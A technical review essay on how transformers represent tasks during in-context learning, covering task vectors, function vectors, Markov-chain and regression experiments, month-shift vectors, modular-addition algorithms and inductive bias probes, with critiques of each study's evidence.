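Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next state in sequences from Markov chains. A Markov chain moves at random between states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Each of their chains has ten states and a table of 100 transition probabilities. They drew $K$ tables at random, kept them fixed, and generated each training sequence from one of them. Every transition in a sequence serves as a demonstration, and the current state is the query.

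A network can predict the next state well in two ways. It can recognise which chain produced the sequence and use that chain's table, which it must have stored in its weights. Or it can estimate the transition probabilities from the sequence itself, which also works for chains it has never seen. Gibson and colleagues told these strategies apart by measuring the KL divergence between the network's next-state distributions and those of ideal predictors. When trained on fewer than about 94 chains, the network learned to recognise them. With more chains, it first learned to estimate the probabilities, and switched to recognition only after much more training. They extrapolate that the switch no longer happens above roughly 7,000 chains.

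Only the recognising network builds a task vector. The estimating network uses an induction head to average the states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state, so it doesn't need a summary of the whole chain.

In the recognising network, the first layer turns each pair of neighbouring states into an embedding $\lambda$, the second attention layer averages these embeddings, and the last feed-forward network $\psi$ combines the average with the current state $s_n$ to give the prediction $\hat\pi_n$:

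$$\varphi = \frac{\lambda(s_0, s_1) + \lambda(s_1, s_2) + \dots + \lambda(s_{n-1}, s_n)}{n}, \qquad \hat\pi_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi)$$

The embedding has to treat the previous and current states as a unit. If it only added one vector for the previous state and another for the current state, "ABAB" and "AABB" would have the same average. Dong and colleagues' blended demonstration has this weakness because it averages the inputs and outputs separately, so it doesn't preserve which input went with which output.

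### A posterior over tasks

Gibson and colleagues conclude that the vector $\varphi$ represents a posterior over tasks, meaning the probability of each task given the examples so far. For example, a sequence of states A and B could come from either of two chains that are equally likely at the start. Chain 1 stays in its current state 80% of the time and chain 2 stays 40% of the time. The sequence "AAB" contains one stay and one switch, which has probability $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$ under chain 1 and $0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$ under chain 2. The posterior is therefore $0.16/0.40 = 40\%$ for chain 1 and 60% for chain 2. The best prediction weights the chains by these probabilities, so the probability of another B is $0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.4 = 56\%$.

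Comparing "AAB" with "BBA" separates the three things that a task vector might hold:

| | After "AAB" | After "BBA" |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics of the examples | one A→A, one A→B | one B→B, one B→A |
| Posterior over tasks | 40% chain 1, 60% chain 2 | 40% chain 1, 60% chain 2 |
| Output | 56% B, 44% A | 56% A, 44% B |

To test whether $\varphi$ holds the network's prediction, Gibson and colleagues took a network trained on 128 chains, saved the output of its second attention layer on one sequence, and patched it into a run on another. The network's predictions were then close to those of an ideal predictor that takes the posterior from the first sequence and the current state from the second. If the vector had held the prediction, the network would have repeated its prediction for the first sequence. In the example, moving the vector from "AAB" into a run that ends in A should make the network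 predict A with 56% probability.

As they point out, this result would look the same if $\varphi$ held transition statistics from which the last feed-forward network worked out the posterior. They therefore trained one linear decoder to identify the chain from $\varphi$ and another to recover the transition statistics. For each decoder, they compared its loss $\mathcal{L}$ with the loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{own}}$ on vectors optimised for that same purpose and the loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rival}}$ on vectors optimised for the other purpose:

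$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{\mathcal{L} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{own}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{rival}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{own}}}$$

A score of 0 means that $\varphi$ is as good as a vector built for the purpose, and a score of 1 means that it is no better than a vector built for the rival purpose. The score for statistics was above 1 for every number of chains and size of hidden state tested. The score for identity was below 1 as long as the number of chains was small enough relative to the size of the hidden state.

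The comparison is somewhat uneven, because they tested the identity decoder on the training chains but the statistics decoder on new ones. The two kinds of content also overlap. If $T_k$ is the table of chain $k$, then, leaving aside the first state,

$$\log P(k \mid s_0, \dots, s_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log T_k(s_i \mid s_{i-1}) + c$$

where $c$ is the same for every chain. The log posterior is thus a weighted count of the transitions, and a network could compute it by averaging pair embeddings, provided it also knows the length of the sequence. A vector that holds the posterior is itself a summary of the statistics, one that keeps only what distinguishes the training chains from each other. It would naturally do badly on new chains. For larger numbers of chains, neither decoder passed the test, so the finding is firm only where the network has few tasks to remember.

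The training data also affects what the vector holds. Gibson and colleagues built a simplified network that cannot form an induction head. The network learned to carry the transition statistics in the vector, and could predict new chains, when it was trained on many chains and the vector had about 100 dimensions or more, enough for the whole transition table. When trained on few chains, it relied on recognition even if the vector had room for the table.

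An observer who knows the two tables in the example can recover the posterior from the output, because $0.8p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.56$ has the single solution $p = 0.4$. With 128 chains this generally fails, because the posterior has 127 free numbers and a distribution over ten states has only nine. Patching the same vector into runs with each of the ten current states would still yield only 90. Recovering the posterior is easier after a long sequence, because it concentrates on one chain, whose predictions are easy to recognise.

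### Measuring whether tasks are separable

In *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) studied when such representations form. They trained a 12-layer transformer on regression problems with 16 input numbers, where the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. In each prompt, only four weights are nonzero, and they always form one of four non-overlapping blocks. A network needs about four examples to find the weights if it has identified the block, but may need 16 if it has not.

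Early in training, the hidden states at layer 5 did not separate by block, and the network's errors resembled those of a 16-dimensional method. Then one block separated from the rest, and the network began solving that block as a four-dimensional problem. Later all four separated, and performance became close to optimal. Replacing the layer-5 states with the average state for the right block reduced the error, while using the average for a wrong block raised it sharply. When only one block had separated, swapping averages among the other three, which still formed one cluster, made little difference.

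The weights vary from prompt to prompt, so they largely cancel out in these averages. The clusters therefore represent only part of the task. The patch can determine which block the later layers use, but the network must still get the weights from the demonstrations in some other way.

To measure separability in large models, Han and colleagues define task decodability. They collect 100 hidden states per task from the token just before the answer, and assign each state to the task most common among its ten nearest neighbours. The score is the share of states assigned correctly, at the best layer. They applied it to two groups of six tasks, adding to each group a control task with random answers. In one group, the model has to give the first noun, verb or other part of speech in a sentence. In the other, it has to combine two five-digit binary numbers with an operator such as AND or XOR. These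 are the results for Llama 3.1 8B with four demonstrations:

| | Parts of speech: decodability | Parts of speech: accuracy | Binary operators: decodability | Binary operators: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.68 | 25.5% | 0.43 | 26.2% |
| First 10 layers fine-tuned | 0.95 | 69.4% | 0.85 | 90.2% |
| Last 10 layers fine-tuned | 0.68 | 33.9% | 0.43 | 66.3% |
| Improved prompt | 0.97 | 34.4% | 0.90 | 57.2% |

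Llama and Gemma 2 were generally more accurate on tasks with higher decodability. Decodability and accuracy also rose together during the pre-training of OLMo 7B. Han and colleagues patched in average states from prompts where the model had recognised the task. This raised accuracy by up to about 14% on the most separable tasks, such as finding nouns, but only by about 2% on poorly separated ones, such as XOR.

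Good answers are thus some evidence of separable states, but the table shows that accuracy and decodability can each improve without the other. The improved prompt made the parts of speech almost perfectly decodable but left accuracy at 34.4%, so a model can recognise a task and still lack a good procedure for it. Fine-tuning the last ten layers raised accuracy on the operators by 40 points. It could not have changed decodability, because the best layer for measuring that comes before those ten.

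The operators also show how hard it is to separate a task's identity from the statistics of its answers. With random inputs, AND and NOR produce the digit 1 a quarter of the time, OR and NAND three quarters of the time, and XOR, XNOR and the control half the time. A classifier that used only this proportion could narrow the seven tasks down to groups of two, two and three. Guessing within the groups, it would be right three times in seven, or 43%, the same as the original model's score. The match may be a coincidence, and the scores vary between tasks, but the states for XOR and XNOR did overlap with those for the control. Han and colleagues suggest that models encode AND and OR better because these are more common in text. Llama's states may also partly reflect the proportion of ones in the demonstrated answers. Choosing inputs so that every operator produces the same proportion of ones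 would help to decide between these explanations.

### Networks that do not form a single task vector

Some networks learn a family of tasks without separating them. Han and colleagues trained one network on linear regression, sparse linear regression, leaky ReLU regression (linear regression with a bend in the function) and quadratic regression. It learned all but quadratic regression, yet its states for the different kinds of problem overlapped heavily. Removing attention heads one at a time showed that the three tasks it learned relied on many of the same heads. If one algorithm solves every problem, the network can apply it without representing which kind of problem it was given.

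In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested how a network's design affects the result. Their main task is regression with six inputs and new weights for each function. They took the hidden state at a demonstrated answer and injected it into a run with a new input and no demonstrations. In a three-layer network with 50 prompts per function, the mean squared error was about 0.25. Random predictions gave about 1.2, and the demonstrations themselves gave somewhat less than 0.25. With a single prompt per function, injection did no better than chance.

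The vector was clearest at about the prompt length where further examples stopped reducing the error, and it faded in longer prompts. It also faded in deeper networks. With five or six layers, no single layer gave a consistently useful vector, although the networks still solved the problems from demonstrations. Wider hidden states also weakened the vector for regression. Yang and colleagues suggest that a larger network can compute the regression solution directly from the examples, without storing it along the way. But wider hidden states made the vector clearer on a discrete task, where the answer to $x$ is $ax + b$ modulo 1,000, with only nine combinations of $a$ and $b$.

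They also compared four methods of extracting a task vector. One copies the hidden state, as Hendel and colleagues did. Another adds the difference between the states with and without demonstrations, and a third adds only the main direction of that difference. The fourth learns how to mix the copied state with the query's own state. The choice of method hardly affected whether they could detect a task vector, though the learned mixture worked slightly worse. The prompt format mattered far more. All four methods found a vector when each input was followed directly by its output, but none did when an arrow token separated them.

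The reverse happens in pre-trained language models, where Hendel and colleagues found the task vector at the arrow. Yang and colleagues suspect that language models have learned from text what an arrow means, while for a small network it is just an extra position. Whatever the reason, failing to find a vector at one position is little evidence about whether there is one at another.

Researchers can also train a network to have a task vector. Yang and colleagues added a second training objective that penalises errors when the network has to answer from one injected hidden state. In eight-layer networks, ordinary training left almost no usable vector, while the added objective produced one that worked nearly as well as demonstrations, provided it came from a middle or late layer. Both kinds of network did about equally well on ordinary prompts, so accuracy on those prompts did not show which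 kind had a task vector. Some unusual prompts did separate them. For example, the networks with the added objective did much better when the examples switched partway through from one arithmetic rule to another.

### Learning which heads to combine

Function vectors give equal weight to a few selected heads. Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, instead learn a weight $\omega_{\ell j}$ for every head and build a separate vector for each layer:

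$$v_\ell = \sum_j \omega_{\ell j}\,\bar a_{\ell j}$$

Here $\bar a_{\ell j}$ is the head's average output on prompts for the task. Training adjusts the weights to improve the model's answers but keeps the model's own parameters fixed.

In GPT-J, these vectors achieved the highest accuracy in 29 of 30 comparisons across 15 language tasks. Without demonstrations, they reached 53.5% accuracy on antonyms, compared with 35.2% for Todd and colleagues' function vector, and 53.5% on French translation, compared with 23.4%. On synonyms, accuracy rose from 2.7% to 18.8%. One weight per head is far too little to store the synonyms themselves, so the heads' outputs must contain usable information that an equally weighted sum of the top ten heads leaves out.

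The regression experiments used a 12-layer GPT-2 network with 96 heads. For linear functions, its training prompts had up to 41 examples. Its errors grew on longer prompts because it had never learned to use the later positions. Function vectors helped somewhat with linear functions, and the learned combination kept the error close to its level at the trained length. Fine-tuning about 196,000 of the network's parameters on long prompts brought no notable improvement.

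Saglam and colleagues attribute the success to the last hidden states, which came to resemble those of the network at its trained length. They estimated the KL divergence between the two distributions of states:

| Network on the longest prompts | Linear | Sparse linear | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vector | 1.098 | 1.110 | 0.103 |
| Function vector | 0.646 | 0.572 | 0.223 |
| Learned combination | 0.300 | 0.096 | 0.038 |

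These distributions pool many functions, so they could match even if the network used one function in place of another. The prompts also contained the examples, so the learned vectors may mainly have corrected the network's handling of unfamiliar positions, allowing it to infer the function from the examples as usual. Injecting one function's vector into a prompt for another would test whether the vector carries the function, but Saglam and colleagues did not report such a test.

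### A subspace for the concept

The theory in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* extends the idea of a posterior to tasks that vary continuously. It assumes that an input has many dimensions but that the tasks depend on only a few of them. In the simplest case there is one such coordinate, $z$, and the output is $y = \beta z$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The task is then the number $\beta$. If $\beta$ has a standard normal distribution before any examples, the posterior after examples $(z_i, y_i)$ is also normal, with

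$$\text{mean} = \frac{\sum_i z_i y_i}{\sigma^2 + \sum_i z_i^2}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \sum_i z_i^2}$$

With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and the examples $(1,\, 1.2)$ and $(1,\, 1.8)$, the mean is 1 and the variance is one third. More examples narrow the range of plausible tasks. These results concern regression formulas, not trained transformers, but they suggest that a language model might also store its estimate of the task in a few directions of the hidden state.

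The paper tested this in Llama 3 8B on 34 factual relations, such as country to capital. At layer 30 of 32, it found a subspace of 73 dimensions out of 4,096, and patched that part of the hidden state from a prompt with 12 good demonstrations into one without consistent demonstrations:

| Patched part | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 40.0% |
| 73-dimensional subspace | 60.5% |
| The other 4,023 dimensions | 40.0% |
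| Whole hidden state | 65.5% |

The subspace recovered 78.8% of the gap to the model's 66.0% score with good demonstrations. In another test, the researchers took the state for the same subject under a different relation and transferred only the part that lies in the subspace. The model switched to the answer for the new relation 58.8% of the time, compared with 2.3% for a random subspace of the same size.

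The patch may have moved a word such as "Paris" instead of the relation "capital of", because the method defines the subspace by the answers. It selects the directions in which hidden states two layers before the end vary together with the unembedding vectors of the correct answers' first tokens. By then the model has probably computed an answer, and the donor state in the swap concerned the same subject, so it could already contain the new answer. The averages for 34 relations span at most 34 dimensions, which leaves at least 39 of the subspace's 73 dimensions that could encode individual answers. Gibson and colleagues' patching avoids this problem because the donor and the recipient can have different current states. The equivalent test here would patch the state from a prompt about France's capital into a prompt about Japan and check whether the model outputs "Tokyo" or "Paris".

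The rest of the hidden state also carries information about the task. When the researchers injected it into prompts without demonstrations, accuracy rose from 39% to 58% as the number of demonstrations it was computed from grew from one to twelve. The subspace reached about 66% in the same test.

### From small networks to language models

For tasks such as naming capitals, a language model has to resemble the network that recognises its chains. Demonstrations about Italy and Spain don't contain the word "Tokyo", so the model must supply it from its weights, and the demonstrations can only help select what it supplies. When labels have arbitrary meanings, the model has to work out the pairing from the prompt, as the estimating network does, and may not need a task vector.

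The recognising network supports the view that a task representation points to a procedure. Its vector encodes which chain is likely, and its last feed-forward network stores the tables. In the simplified version, removing one layer from that final part cut the number of chains the network could usefully memorise by a factor of about ten, so much of the computation is table lookup. A posterior is a graded pointer, since it can refer to several tasks at once. The simple answer-set view fails in this setting because all the chains have the same ten possible outputs and their tables are unrelated, so no fixed bonus for certain states could turn one table into another.

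But the researchers designed it that way. In language, naming capitals and forming past tenses have different answers, so a model that identifies the set of answers has often identified the task. Language tasks also aren't a fixed list of unrelated items. When Han and colleagues let their blocks of weights overlap, the network hadn't fully separated the overlapping ones by the end of training. A language model's "posterior" may likewise range over broad, overlapping kinds of task.

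Differences in size also make it hard to generalise from small networks to language models. The regression networks lost their single task vector as they grew deeper, which favours the view that a task has no single representation, but Llama models with 32 layers or more do have task vectors that work when injected. Small networks therefore show which mechanisms training can produce and under what conditions, but not which of them a language model uses for a given task.

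## Whether correct answers identify the function that produced them

A researcher who trains a small network chooses its tasks, but one who studies a language model has to infer the task from the model's answers. A set of correct answers usually fits several functions. If a model answers "March" with "April", the function could be "the next month", "a neighbouring month" or "a month with five letters". Researchers who study function vectors and task vectors mostly judge a vector by how far it raises accuracy, so they face this problem whenever they name the task a vector represents.

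### Month vectors that perform the wrong task

An experiment posted on a forum in 2026 shows how such a label can be wrong. The task was to shift a month forward by a fixed number $k$, so with $k = 3$ the demonstrations included "March → June". Values of $k$ from 0 to 11 give twelve tasks, all with the same twelve possible answers. The experimenters used Todd and colleagues' method to extract a vector for each task from Llama 3.2 3B, then repeated the extraction with demonstrations that used only some of the months.

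The vectors passed three common checks. The model could perform the shifts when the prompt included demonstrations, even on months the demonstrations left out. Vectors from separate halves of the prompts were nearly identical, with cosine similarities of at least 0.98. Injecting the vectors without demonstrations also raised accuracy, and even the worst vectors, from prompts that used only September to December, raised it from 0.08 to 0.26. Yet for most values of $k$, those vectors made the model name a month next to the query.

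To see how an average can hide this, suppose a vector always produces the next month:

| Query | Output | Right answer for $k=1$ | Right answer for $k=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | April | April | August |
| June | July | July | November |
| October | November | November | March |

Accuracy is 100% for $k=1$ and 0% for $k=5$. The average, 50%, could also come from a vector that performs both tasks moderately well.

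The experimenters therefore scored each vector against its likeliest rival. Their margin is the share of outputs that fit the intended shift minus the share that are neighbours of the query. They left out $k = 0$, 1 and 11, where the right answer is the query itself or one of its neighbours. A margin of 1 means that the vector always performs the intended shift, and −1 means that it always gives a neighbour:

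| Months in the demonstrations | Different months per prompt | Accuracy with demonstrations, hardest shift | Margin after injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 8.6 | 38% | +0.35 |
| Nine | 7.1 | 44% | +0.34 |
| January to June | 4.9 | 83% | −0.31 |
| July to December | 4.9 | 81% | −0.46 |
| January to April | 3.0 | 61% | −0.70 |
| September to December | 3.0 | 54% | −0.94 |

The post's figures suggest that the bad vectors for $k=0$, $k=1$ and $k=11$ still performed their own tasks, although the post describes the bad vectors as ignoring $k$. For the September to December vectors, 95% of outputs were neighbours, so a margin of −0.94 leaves about 1% for right answers on the nine middle shifts. An overall accuracy of 0.26 then requires almost perfect scores on the other three, since $(3 + 9 \times 0.01)/12 \approx 0.26$. If the vectors had picked one of the two neighbours at random regardless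 of $k$, they would have been right half the time for $k=1$ and $k=11$ and never for $k=0$, for an average of about 0.09.

The experimenters think the prompts contain too few different months, which leaves the task ambiguous. But a single demonstration such as "January → June" already rules out a neighbour, and the model solved the task from these same prompts. The information seems to get lost between the prompt and the vector, possibly because the twelve vectors shared 80 to 95% of their content and the size of the shift was only a small correction. The four sets that failed were also blocks of consecutive months, unlike the nine-month set, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of spacing. Testing four scattered months would help separate them.

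The failures also bear on the answer-set view, because they show that the vector had not simply made the demonstrated answers more likely. With $k=5$ and demonstrations from September to December, all the demonstrated answers fall between February and May. But when the query was one of the four demonstrated months, the model always named a neighbouring month, such as September or November for "October".

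Experimenters can score existing outputs against a rival function without extra runs, but they have to guess what the rival might be. Here, they found it by reading the outputs. The evidence comes from one forum post on one model and one family of tasks. It also covers only one extraction method, because Hendel and colleagues' method gave no vector that performed the middle shifts, even with all twelve months.

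### Comparing whole distributions

Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose a measure that does not depend on naming a rival. They compare the model's predictions after injection with its own predictions when it sees the demonstrations $Z$:

$$d_{\text{NTP}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{demonstrations}}(\cdot \mid x, Z)\,\|\,P_{\text{vector}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

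The measure needs no correct labels for the test queries. It would probably have shown that the month vectors do not reproduce the model's outputs with demonstrations. If the model gives the right month a probability of 83% with demonstrations and 1% with the vector, the divergence on that query is at least 3.3, whichever wrong month the model then ranks highest. The average over all shifts would still be high.

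Kwon and colleagues tested four kinds of vector on four classification datasets in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, drawing new demonstrations 20 times. Within each method, lower divergence correlated with higher accuracy, and most correlations were stronger than 0.6 in magnitude. But because they rescale the distribution to cover only the permitted labels, the measure cannot detect answers outside that set. Yang, Cho and Inoue found such answers to be the main problem in zero-shot classification.

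A close match also leaves open how the model arrives at its predictions. Kwon and colleagues demonstrate this, perhaps unintentionally, with a method they designed to reduce the divergence. They record the final hidden state for 256 unlabelled queries, once with demonstrations ($h_{\text{demo}}$) and once without ($h_0$). They then fit a matrix $W$ so that

$$W h_0 \approx h_{\text{demo}} - h_0$$

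and add $W h_0$ to the final hidden state of each new query. Average accuracy on eight datasets rose well above that of earlier vectors:

| | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 59.2% | 63.5% |
| Function vector | 60.0% | 66.8% |
| Hendel and colleagues' task vector | 69.4% | 70.8% |
| Fitted matrix | 79.5% | 75.5% |
| Demonstrations | 83.0% | 82.7% |

In Llama 3.1 8B, the fitted matrix also had the lowest divergence on every dataset. But the model doesn't use demonstrations by applying such a matrix. The matrix acts after the last layer, so it cannot trigger a procedure in later layers. It produces a different vector for each query, and $h_0$ already reflects most of the processing of the query.

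The matrix can also make one model behave like another. Kwon and colleagues extended the method to use vectors from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 in the 7-billion-parameter version. The smaller model's average accuracy rose from 73.6% to 80.0%, about what the larger model reached with its own vectors. But its accuracy on a dataset of question types fell from 84.3% to 71.2%. The larger model did worse than the smaller one on that dataset when both saw demonstrations, so the transfer seems to have carried over the larger model's weaknesses as well as its strengths.

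### Moving an operation to different symbols

If a vector encodes an operation such as "previous item", it should work on items that share no words with those it was extracted from. In Todd and colleagues' work, the next-item and previous-item tasks had the same possible answers. Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, kept the operation and changed the answers, using three sets of sixteen symbols: the integers 0 to 15, the letters a to p, and the four-digit binary strings. On each set, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct had to find the next item, the previous item, or the mirror image, which swaps the first item with the last. The prompts described the operations in words instead of demonstrating them.

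Take the integer 3. Shan subtracts the hidden state for "next" from the hidden state for "previous", which gives a contrast for that input:

$$\Delta(x) = h(\text{previous}, x) - h(\text{next}, x)$$

She then adds the contrast to a prompt that asks for the letter after "i". This should shift the model's output from "j" towards "h" if the contrast encodes the operation, but not if it encodes the answers 2 and 4. A contrast that encoded the answers' positions in the sequence would also fail to produce the shift, because "i" is at position 8, five places further along than the integer.

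Let $M$ be the log probability of "h" minus that of "j". Shan measures recovery as

$$R = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{next}}}{M_{\text{previous}} - M_{\text{next}}}$$

so that 0 means no effect and 1 means an effect as large as changing the instruction itself. Averaged over both directions between integers and letters, the recovery was 0.554. Random vectors of the same length gave about 0.03, but contrasts between the wrong operations gave about 0.287. Only the difference of 0.267 is specific to the operation, and it was much larger in one direction (0.375) than in the other (0.159).

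A wrong contrast could work if it also starts from "next", because it would share the step away from "next". Lowering the probability of "j" raises $M$ even if "h" gains nothing. A recovery of 0.554 is also modest, because the two letters become equally likely at 0.5 if the model is about equally sure of its answer under both instructions.

This was the only one of 36 combinations of wording, symbol sets and operations to pass in both halves of the experiment. Shan tested only combinations on which the model was accurate enough, 12 in the first half and 6 in the second, so the other 35 are not all evidence against transfer. The one that passed is evidence that part of an operation's representation in this model is independent of the output vocabulary. The result covers one model and two adjacent layers, and we can infer little from it about vectors that come from demonstrations.

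### Two ways to add on a circle

The same uncertainty applies to whole models. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Some had ordinary attention, while others had attention fixed to weight all positions equally. Both kinds reached 100% accuracy, but the researchers concluded that the two kinds used different algorithms.

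Both kinds place the numbers around circles, like the hours on a clock face. In what the paper calls the Clock algorithm, the network adds the angles of the two numbers, much as one works out that three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. In the Pizza algorithm, it takes the midpoint between the two numbers. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the line identifies the sum. For inputs $a$ and $b$ and a candidate answer $c$, the logits from one circle are

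$$\text{Clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

where $w$ is the angle between neighbouring numbers. On an ordinary clock face, $w$ is 30 degrees, and three pairs that add up to 8 give the right answer these logits:

| Pair | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 7 | 1 | 0 |

In the Pizza algorithm, opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7 on a 12-number circle, have their midpoint at the centre. Every line passes through the centre, so the midpoint doesn't determine the answer. With 59 numbers, no pair is exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still give a weak signal, and the networks use several circles to compensate. When the researchers kept only one circle in a Pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%.

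These networks give the same answers on all 3,481 pairs, so an observer needs the full output distribution to distinguish them. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the correct answer's logit varies among pairs with the same difference $a-b$, as a fraction of its variation over all pairs. The fraction was 0.17 in their example of a Pizza network and 0.85 in their Clock network. The logits therefore contain evidence about the algorithm, but only for an observer who already has both candidates in mind.

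McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later disputed how different the algorithms are. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they describe both as versions of one method, which resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By that theorem, the remainders of a whole number from 0 to 90 on division by 7 and by 13 are enough to identify it. Similarly, each circle in the networks narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and several circles together narrow it to one. The researchers accept that the low-level computations can differ, just as two programs can search a graph in the same order with different data structures.

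Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the Clock algorithm does not arise in practice. Adding angles requires multiplication, because

$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

But the inputs to the neurons after the attention layer are well approximated by a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$, with no product terms. In the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released, these inputs formed the same disc of midpoints as in the Pizza network. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same pattern. A design that passes the two numbers on side by side, without adding them, gave a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut) instead, although the disc is a flattened version of it.

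This is strong evidence that the networks share an early step, but their logits still differ in the way Zhong and colleagues measured. Whether that difference means the networks use two algorithms or two variants of one depends on how much detail one includes when describing an algorithm. The claim that a function vector "points to a procedure" is ambiguous in the same way.

### One image from two kinds of network

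The logits of the addition networks gave a hint of a difference. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes networks whose outputs give almost none. These are small networks, not transformers, and each takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour. Running one on every position draws a picture, which is therefore a complete record of the network's behaviour.

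Visitors to a website bred images by choosing the ones they liked, and one of the resulting networks draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train a second network of equivalent design to reproduce that skull, and the two pictures look identical. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the mouth and eyes. The trained network's neurons show a disorderly patchwork, and symmetry appears only at the output.

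Changing one weight at a time shows how the two networks differ. Changing some weights in the bred network opens the skull's mouth or makes it wink, while changes in the trained network distort the picture without any clear pattern. This evidence still comes from outputs, but they are the outputs of altered networks, which a user who can only send queries never sees.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that language models have similarly fragmented representations, but they argue this mainly by analogy. They report that GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers all three times they tried, but failed all three times with chickens, ducks and geese. Two prompts to a model from 2020 are weak evidence about current models.

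Gradient descent does not always produce such disorder in transformers. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences jointly generated by five independent hidden processes. Each combination of the five outputs appeared as a single token, so nothing in the text marked the separate processes. A joint representation would have needed 242 dimensions, but the network used about 10, with a separate subspace for each process. This result bears on whether unrelated things get mixed together, but it doesn't test Kumar and colleagues' other concern, that a model may store the same concept several times.

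### Inferring assumptions from new tasks

The best case for behavioural methods comes from watching how a model learns something new. A small amount of data never settles how to extrapolate, so a model's predictions beyond the data reflect its own assumptions. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) therefore fine-tune a model on many small datasets that follow a known theory, then check whether its predictions on new inputs follow the theory too. They call this method an inductive bias probe.

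Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted positions in unfamiliar solar systems with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$. They searched for the formula that best described its predictions and found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a model that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

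For the board game Othello, they assigned 0 or 1 at random to every board position and fine-tuned models on a few examples. If $m(x)$ is a model's prediction after the moves $x$, two probabilities matter:

$$P\big(m(x) = m(x') \mid \text{same board}\big), \qquad P\big(m(x) \ne m(x') \mid \text{different boards}\big)$$

A model that represents the task in terms of boards should treat identical boards alike and separate different ones. The transformer's top choice of move was legal about 90% of the time, but on a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.70 on the first measure and 0.62 on the second. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84. Models with better scores also learned other facts about the board more easily, such as which player had more pieces.

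The models tended to treat different boards alike when the same moves were legal on both. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned models to reconstruct the board, the models often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the real one. They kept the information that determined the possible outputs and often lost the rest, which is close to the answer-set view. Ordinary play could hardly have revealed this, since a model can choose legal moves without knowing the whole board.

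A poor score has more than one explanation, however. Fine-tuning changes the model, and it might fail to use a law that the model has stored. In the planetary case, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found in *From Kepler to Newton* that the model had never properly learned which positions were close together. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token, and a linear readout of the model's token embeddings recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of only 0.86. A model that represents coordinates this poorly would struggle to compute distances, and therefore the forces that depend on them.

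Liu and colleagues fed in the coordinates as numbers and added noise during training to limit the build-up of errors. What the transformers learned then depended on how much of the past they could see. With a long history, they fitted an ellipse to the path and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done. With a short one, they represented forces, as in Newton's theory. For small time steps, the two latest positions are enough:

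$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} - GM\frac{r_t}{\|r_t\|^3}\,(\Delta t)^2$$

Fitting an ellipse to a planet's past positions and computing the forces on the planet predict the same path if nothing disturbs the orbit. If something knocked the planet off course, the two methods should disagree. A network that fits one ellipse to the whole history would mix the old orbit with the new one, while a network that computes forces would need only the positions after the knock.

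### What answers can rule out

One well-chosen query can refute a claim about what a vector or model computes, even when many ordinary queries may not. A function that differs from the intended one on a tenth of all queries has a 0.5% chance of passing 50 random tests, since $0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$. If it differs on one query in a thousand, it has a 95% chance. Random testing is a slow way to rule out such a function, so it is better to look for queries on which the two functions disagree.

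If the month vectors had merely been too weak, the model would have kept repeating the query, as it did without them. Instead, it consistently made the error of choosing a neighbour, which is evidence that the vectors caused a different behaviour.

There are only 144 combinations of month and shift, so an experimenter could test them all and know exactly which function the vectors produce under that prompt and injection strength. The answers still would not determine how the network computes them, as the addition networks show. The full output distribution narrows the possibilities, but the identifiability theorems cover only the final hidden state and require the distributions to match exactly.

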